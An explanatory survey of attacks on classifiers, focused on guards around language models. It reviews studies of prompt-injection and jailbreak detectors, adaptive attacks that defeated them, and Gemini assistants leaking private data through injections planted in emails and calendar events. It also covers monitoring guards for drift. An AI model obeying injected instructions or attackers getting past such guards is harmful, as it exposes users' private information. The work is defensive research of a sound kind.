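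The detector rejects a clean image whenever its own attack succeeds on it, so its false positive rate is roughly the success rate of that attack on clean images. On a fragile network, the detector therefore misses fewer crafted images but rejects more clean ones. Making the network less fragile greatly reduces these false positives. After Zhang and colleagues used adversarial training on the CIFAR-10 network, their second detector rejected 32.2% of clean images at a radius of 0.5, down from 93.6%, and still caught at least 99% of crafted ones. This kind of detection works best in addition to adversarial training, so a defender should still expect to need that training.

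A defender also can't check whether the proof covers a particular crafted image, because that requires the original, which only the attacker has. So although researchers can measure the last column of the table in an experiment, a defender can't check it for each image in use.

Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack tailored to the detector, searching for a wrong label with the largest possible margin. It never succeeded on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it got past the simpler detector in at most 2.8% of attempts. But they did not design it to make the detector's own ten-step search fail, which an attacker might do by finding inputs where the gradient is misleading. Until someone has tried this, nobody can rely on the detector against skilled attackers. The detector is much faster than randomized smoothing, taking 0.19 seconds per ImageNet image compared with 3.8 seconds.

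### Measures outside the model

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need a robust model, because they can make attacks harder by changing the system around the model. For example, a company could require a different credit card for each account. If the classifier misses 1% of unaltered malicious inputs and each account allows ten independent tries, a selection attack takes about ten accounts on average. The attacker would then need about ten cards, which costs much more than opening free accounts.

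Withholding feedback slows the attacker's search. Researchers once got past a spam filter made by Proofpoint by training a copy of it on information that the filter had added to delivered emails. Raff and colleagues recommend that a face recognition service return only "match" or "no match", which hides the scores. This doesn't stop attackers altogether, because Lowd and Meek's method needs only to know whether a spam filter accepted each message. Withholding feedback also doesn't affect passive attackers, since they don't use any.

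Changing the model makes earlier attacks obsolete. Raff and colleagues think even quarterly retraining helps, because an attacker then works with outdated knowledge. They cite a 2021 study in which attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attacks with full access. However, if an attack takes only an afternoon to build, the attacker still has plenty of time to use it before the next quarterly retraining.

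A defender can also require evidence that is hard to fake. Criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government tax office's face recognition system, and collected $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office could have registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key for signing invoices. An impostor would then have needed to steal a key or appear at the office, so a better deepfake would not have helped.

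They support their case with a simple calculation. Suppose a standard model has accuracy A on ordinary inputs and always fails under attack, while a robust model has the lower accuracy A − z on everything. If a share p of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when:

z = A × p

If a standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. Many robust models lose more accuracy than this 0.95-point margin. But the result depends heavily on how much damage a successful attack does. If it does ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model can lose up to 8.7 percentage points and still be worth using.

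The share of inputs that are attacks is also hard to know. Raff and colleagues used their own judgement, supported by eight case studies, to assign probabilities such as "low" or "medium" to different attacks. They recommend auditing a random sample of inputs to put an upper limit on the share. By the same calculation as for miss rates, finding no attacks among 300 inputs is evidence that the share is below about 1%, if the auditors would recognize an attack.

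Measures outside the model work badly if attackers can get their own copy of it. The antivirus company Cylance sold its product to the public, and researchers extracted material that the product used to recognize harmless programs. Adding this material to malware made the product accept the malware. Limiting queries could not have prevented this, because the researchers had their own copy. Raff and colleagues agree that a robust model was one of the few workable remedies. They also recommend robust models for some governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models.

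### Whether a simpler model is enough

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* makes a different argument against adversarial training, which is that a well-chosen ordinary model may already be harder to attack in network intrusion detection. For the paper, elShehaby and Matrawy ran about 2,200 experiments on one public collection of network traffic. They varied the depth of the neural network, the number of features, and the activation function, which turns each unit's input into its output.

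The recommended design has one hidden layer and uses 30 of the 123 available features and the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input. When attackers with full access could change each feature by up to 0.5 (half a standard deviation for the numerical features), fewer than 30% of attacks succeeded. Against two deeper, adversarially trained networks, more than 50% of attacks succeeded on one and more than 60% on the other. The simple network took only 8 seconds to train and classified unaltered traffic almost perfectly.

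Using fewer features should make a network safer, because the attacker has fewer small changes to add up. But attacks sometimes succeeded more often against networks with 12 features than against those with 30, perhaps because each remaining feature had more influence on the result.

The comparison with adversarial training isn't quite fair, since the adversarially trained networks were deeper and used all 123 features. To find out whether adversarial training is unnecessary, elShehaby and Matrawy would have to apply it to the simple network as well.

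Their explanation for ReLU's success, gradient masking, is more worrying because all the attacks in their tests used the model's own gradients. The tests could therefore have missed errors that other attacks would find. elShehaby and Matrawy consider gradient attacks impractical against intrusion detectors. If that is true, it is a good reason not to use adversarial training, but it also makes resistance to gradient attacks a poor reason for choosing the simple network. They acknowledge that their design reduces attacks without stopping them.

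### Choosing between two classifiers

Suppose a defender has to choose between two classifiers with the same FPR. Classifier A misses 10% of passive attacks and 90% of active ones. Classifier B, which the developer has trained adversarially, misses 20% and 50%. If a share s of attacks are active, the overall miss rates are:

A: 0.10 × (1 − s) + 0.90 × s = 0.10 + 0.80s

B: 0.20 × (1 − s) + 0.50 × s = 0.20 + 0.30s

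| Share of attacks that are active | A misses | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 18% | 23% |
| 20% | 26% | 26% |
| 30% | 34% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 35% |

B is better once more than 20% of attacks are active. If a successful active attack does four times as much damage as a passive one, that threshold falls to about 6%. The defender could also run both and block any input that either one flags. The pair would miss no more than 10% of passive attacks and 50% of active ones, but might have up to twice as many false positives.

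The defender can easily misjudge the share of active attacks by studying only the attacks that were blocked or only those that succeeded. If the defender uses A and the true share is 20%, active attacks make up less than 3% of the attacks that A blocks but 69% of those it misses.

The share of attackers who craft their inputs may also depend on which classifier the defender chooses. Suppose each successful attack earns the attacker $1, and crafting an input raises the average gain by 80 cents against classifier A but only 30 cents against classifier B. If 10% of attackers can craft an input for less than 30 cents, and another 20% can do it for between 30 and 80 cents, then 30% will eventually craft their inputs against A but only 10% against B. A would then miss 34% of attacks and B would miss 23%. A defender who measured a share of 10% before deployment would have chosen A, expecting it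 to miss only 18%.

This change could take a while, because attackers have to notice that crafting inputs is worthwhile and learn how to do it. It could also happen quickly if somebody sells a tool that does it for them. Raff and colleagues expect crafted inputs to eventually become the easiest way in as a company improves its ordinary security and its model's accuracy.

Measures outside the model can bring the share of attackers who craft inputs back down. If account checks and query limits add 50 cents to the cost of crafting each input, only the 10% of attackers with the lowest crafting costs will still craft inputs against A, and none will against B. A would then miss 18% of attacks and B 20%, so the defender would do slightly better with A, as long as the checks kept working.

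## Both attackers against classifiers that guard language models

Developers often place a classifier, called a guard, around a language model. The guard may read the user's prompt, the emails and web pages the model retrieves, or the model's answer, and blocks whatever it scores as malicious. Some malicious prompts are harmful requests, meaning requests for something the developer forbids. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around the model's own refusals. A prompt injection is an instruction that diverts the model from its proper task. It is indirect if it sits in material the model reads for the user, such as an email containing an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger.

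A passive attacker writes a harmful request or prompt injection in plain language and succeeds if the guard's training data contained too few similar examples. An active attacker searches for wording that the particular guard accepts.

### Why text blurs the line

It is usually clear what a forger changed in a picture or a malware author changed in a program. But someone who asks a language model for help with a crime has to choose some wording, and no version of the request counts as unaltered. As with spam written from scratch, the request has to be compared with what the person would otherwise have sent. Someone who always writes in slang is passive, even if the guard misses the request because its training data contained little slang. The person is active if they tried ten phrasings and kept the slang one because it got through, although the guard receives the same sentence in both cases.

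Refusals make passive and active attackers even harder to tell apart. A spammer may never learn that a message was blocked, but a chatbot usually refuses at once, so anyone who then rewords the request is responding to feedback. Many of these people are harmless. A nurse whose question about a fatal dose is refused may explain it better, changing the input because of the classifier just as an active attacker would. Ten rewordings in a log are therefore not evidence of malice.

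Injections add another complication because they are always written to target some language model. An attacker who adjusts an instruction until an assistant obeys it is making an active attack on the assistant. If the attacker doesn't know that a guard will also check the text, the same injection is a passive attack on the guard.

Many public test sets consist of jailbreaks that people wrote to defeat an earlier model and researchers then saved. These examples stay fixed when a new guard is tested, so most published detection rates for guards measure performance against passive attackers, even when every example is a jailbreak.

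### Testing on datasets the guard has never seen

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 samples in total, of which 47% were malicious. The malicious samples included harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and attempts to extract hidden information. The benign samples included office emails and everyday questions.

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, trained simple classifiers called probes. A probe takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, much as a spam filter does with words.

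Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both the training and test samples, with a split by source, which held out each dataset in turn. The table shows the AUROC for probes on four language models.

| Language model | Cross-validation | Each dataset held out in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
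| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the chance that a random benign text scores higher than a random malicious one rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. As in the earlier example with two normal curves, a classifier with an AUROC near 0.91 can still miss many attacks at a low FPR.

Results on individual datasets were hard to predict. At the default threshold, the Llama probe caught 99% of the injections in the InjecAgent dataset without having trained on any of them, but only 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent injections. The Llama probe's false positive rate on Enron emails was under 1% when its training data included other Enron emails and 17% when it didn't, although the two figures come from different samples.

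### Why the scores fell

Six of the datasets contained only malicious text and five only benign text. A probe that recognized the style of one of these datasets would give the right label without learning anything about attacks. The styles were easy to recognize, since another classifier using the same kind of activations correctly identified the source dataset for 89% of samples. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Fomin also found a gap of 12.5 percentage points among datasets that contained both classes.

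To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a large number of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. If a feature has weight w in the full classifier and weight w₋ᵢ when dataset i is missing from training, its retention is:

r = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all datasets i

A retention near 1 means that the feature is useful whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. That made 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features shortcuts for Llama, and 22 of 50 for Gemma. These counts depend a lot on the cutoff. For Llama, the share of shortcuts rises from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

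Removing the 14 shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features replaced them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. In another test, removing the 16 activation directions that best identified the datasets lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify attacks, so a developer can't delete it without losing accuracy. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

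The datasets may also use different definitions of "malicious", in which case no classifier could match all their labels. Real traffic may be closer to the training data than a held-out dataset is, or further from it. The held-out scores are a much better guide to performance on unfamiliar attacks than the cross-validation scores, but they don't predict the miss rate of any particular service.

### Guards published by a laboratory

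Fomin ran two widely used guards from Meta, Llama Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on the same collection. The table compares them with the Llama probe, tested on held-out datasets at a strict threshold.

| Kind of input | Flagged by Prompt Guard 2 | Flagged by Llama Guard | Flagged by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 59.5% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 27.4% | 53.1% |
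| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100% | 15.2% | 68.7% |
| Benign inputs | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard did very well on harmful requests, which Meta had trained it to recognize, and missed most of the rest. A developer who installed it to stop injections would have little protection, even from attackers who didn't know about it. The probe beat Prompt Guard 2 partly because it had a higher false positive rate, and it needs access to a language model's activations, which customers of a closed model don't have.

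On a service that receives a million benign prompts a day, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would block 4,000 and one of 3% would block 30,000. These rates were measured on benign inputs from public datasets, so the actual numbers could be quite different.

Developers can also ask a general language model to judge each input, but the result depends heavily on how they word the question. Of the four wordings Fomin tried, the least sensitive caught 11% of indirect injections at an FPR of 1.4%, and the most sensitive caught 93% at an FPR of 18.9%. The most sensitive wording also flagged 91% of the benign emails in one dataset.

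### A benchmark for attackers without feedback

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) explicitly tests passive attackers. Its attacker draws injections from a fixed distribution covering six strategies, gets no feedback from the detector and doesn't adapt. An attack succeeds if the detector accepts it, whether or not a language model would then obey it.

They trained three detectors, a word-count model and two small language models (DistilBERT and DeBERTa), on about 27,000 prompts. They also ran four published detectors without retraining them. The F1 score in the table combines the TPR with the share of alarms that are correct. The disguised attacks are injections with altered characters.

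| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test | Disguised attacks caught | Harmless security-related prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count model | 0.966 | 96.5% | 40.9% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 98.8% | 47.0% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 98.7% | 38.3% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 90.6% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 97.0% | 80.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 32.4% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 48.4% | 18.0% |

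The first three had an advantage on the ordinary test because their training data came from the same sources as the test data. They did worse on unfamiliar subjects. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of injections phrased in medical, legal or financial vocabulary, but only 43.5% of those phrased in programming vocabulary. The much simpler word-count model caught 91.6% of the programming injections. Nobody had searched for wording that DistilBERT would miss, so a passive attacker would benefit from such errors.

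The last column covers 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and prompt design. Shire and Kim took 872 from public collections and wrote the other 600 themselves. People could easily tell these prompts from attacks, as two annotators agreed on 199 of the 200 they checked. The high false-positive rates therefore come from badly learned boundaries, not from real overlap. Vocabulary seems partly responsible, since a fixed list of suspicious phrases caught only 3.5% of injections in the ordinary test but flagged 23% of these harmless prompts.

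Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem. In one training run, DeBERTa gave about a third of the harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9. No threshold gave any of the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained both an F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 10% on the prompts from public collections.

They then added 419 harmless security-related examples to the training data. This reduced DeBERTa's FPR from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. A developer who tested only on prompts like the added examples would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

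False positives matter more when attacks are rare. If a share q of inputs are attacks, the share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is:

precision = TPR × q / [TPR × q + FPR × (1 − q)]

Shire and Kim calculate that DeBERTa's precision would be 89% if one input in 10 were an injection, 43% if one in 100 were, and 7% if one in 1,000 were. These figures fit a TPR of about 98% and an FPR of about 1.3% on ordinary inputs. At the lowest injection rate, 93 of every 100 alarms would be false, so human reviewers would soon come to expect any given alarm to be false.

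The threat model excludes both selection attacks and crafted inputs, so the results don't show how well a detector would perform against someone who could try many injections and learn from each response. The high detection rates for disguised attacks are weak evidence of how well detectors would catch new disguises, because the training data already contained the same kinds of alteration. The benchmark covers only single messages in English.

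### A detector trained against adaptive attacks

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) assumes a much stronger attacker, who knows everything about the detector except a secret key. The detector tells a language model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. If the text contains an injected instruction, the model tends to follow it instead of repeating the key, and the detector then flags the text.

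An earlier method, known-answer detection, did this with an ordinary language model. Liu and colleagues trained the model to follow injected instructions more readily, which makes it better at detecting them. They alternated this training with a search for injections that the current detector would miss, so DataSentinel is a form of adversarial training.

They first tested the detector on nine existing attacks, using 35,700 contaminated texts. The miss rate was at most 7% for any combination of tasks, and the false positive rate was at most 1%. Then they built three attacks fitted to the detector. The table gives results, averaged over seven kinds of application, for injections that tried to make an application judge whether a text was positive or negative. The existing attack in the table is the strongest of the nine, and the fitted attack is the only one of the three that used optimization.

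| Detector | Missed, existing attack | Missed, fitted attack | Missed, fitted attack, without the matching task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection | 0% | 42% | 33% |
| DataSentinel without adaptive training | Not reported | 38% | 28% |
| DataSentinel | 0% | 14% | 2% |

The old and new detectors appear equally good against the existing attack, and the difference between them shows up only under the fitted attack. The fitted attack results also show that most of DataSentinel's improvement came from training against an adapting attacker.

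The last column leaves out the application whose task was to classify texts as positive or negative. DataSentinel missed 87% of fitted attacks on that application. Liu and colleagues explain that when the injected task matches the real one, the attack becomes an ordinary adversarial example, which is notoriously hard to detect. DataSentinel detects misplaced instructions, which such an attack doesn't need.

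The other results are encouraging, but they come from attacks that the detector's own developers designed, so the true miss rates are at least as high as those reported. Fomin cites another 2025 study, by Nasr and others, in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and injections. The low FPR may not hold in every application, because Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel may flag text in which a user has included legitimate instructions.

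### Old and new attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models as assistants that could read and write emails and calendar entries. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker plants text in an email or a shared calendar event. The attack succeeds only if Gemini sends the user's private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker. Without defences, at least one of three automatic attack methods succeeded on more than 70% of test examples in every scenario. Developing a highly successful attack could cost less than $10.

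Shi and colleagues then added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time. Four changed the text that Gemini received, and four were classifiers. They tried each defence first against attacks developed on the undefended model, then against adaptive attacks, which were developed with the defence in place. The adaptive attacks did at least as well as the earlier ones in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and attack method.

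In the other eight, the adaptive attack had the lower success rate, which is called hardness inversion. Shi and colleagues suspect a cause similar to gradient masking. A fair estimate of each defence's weakness is therefore the higher of the two success rates.

One of the classifiers flagged text to which a language model assigned low probability. When the classifier's threshold was set for an FPR of 1%, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though it wasn't adapted to the classifier. Shi and colleagues consider 1% a high FPR. At that rate, an assistant that read 100 emails a day would wrongly flag about one of them.

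For Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind trained the model itself to ignore injections, using successful attacks paired with the responses the model should have given. Gemini isn't a classifier, but it faces a similar problem of telling its user's instructions from an attacker's. When the researchers replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. They also ran the attack methods again on Gemini 2.5:

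| Scenario and attack method | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, method A | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, method B | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, method C | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, method A | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, method B | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, method C | 98.6% | 0% |

The average reduction is 47 percentage points, but an attacker can choose the most effective method. For such an attacker, the success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% for email and only from 100% to 94.6% for the calendar. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may partly explain the difference. The replayed prompts involved other tools, so their 18% isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table. Even so, Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was highly resistant.

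The training still stopped most of the old attacks, including ones that used tools absent from training, and Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss in Gemini's general abilities. These tests left out the other safeguards used with Gemini in real products.

### Watching a guard after deployment

A provider rarely learns quickly which of a guard's decisions were wrong, so the guard's miss rate can rise unnoticed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a drift detector that needs no labels. The detector compares the guard's latest 100 or 200 scores with an equal number of earlier ones. It raises an alarm if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, exceeds a threshold.

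Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, mostly harmful. Leong ran 800 tests, covering four guards and five kinds of change. In 86.8% of them, the detector raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With windows of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts, ranging from 24 to 94 depending on the guard and the kind of change. Without recalibration, the false-alarm rate was 5.4 times as high on mixed traffic that more closely resembled real use.

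This test is much easier than the task a provider faces, because the stream switches suddenly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Suppose instead that only a share c of the traffic changes, from score distribution F to G. The new distribution is (1 − c)F + cG, so the gap between new and old is:

largest value of |(1 − c)F + cG − F| = c × largest value of |G − F| ≤ c

If one prompt in 100 changes, the true gap is at most 0.01, but chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.12 between two windows of 100 scores. The detector could therefore detect a flood of new attacks, but not an occasional attacker of either kind.

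Leong also tested whether a second guard could detect inputs crafted against the first. Of 49 such inputs that the first guard accepted, a second guard detected 37, and the best choice of second guard detected 46. The attacker had not targeted the second guard, so these inputs were active attacks on the first guard but passive attacks on the second. In a separate test, the attacker took both guards into account and got low scores from both on 11 of 20 prompts. The exact rates are uncertain because the samples are small and the latest version of the preprint makes nineteen corrections to the previous one.

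A guard can also fail because of how the provider configured it. Some guards are reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer. When Leong limited the output of three such models to 16 tokens (pieces of words), none of them returned a valid score for any of 100 prompts, because the working used up the limit. If the provider's software treats a missing score as "safe", every attacker, passive or active, gets through. Leong recommends treating an empty response as a failure of the guard.
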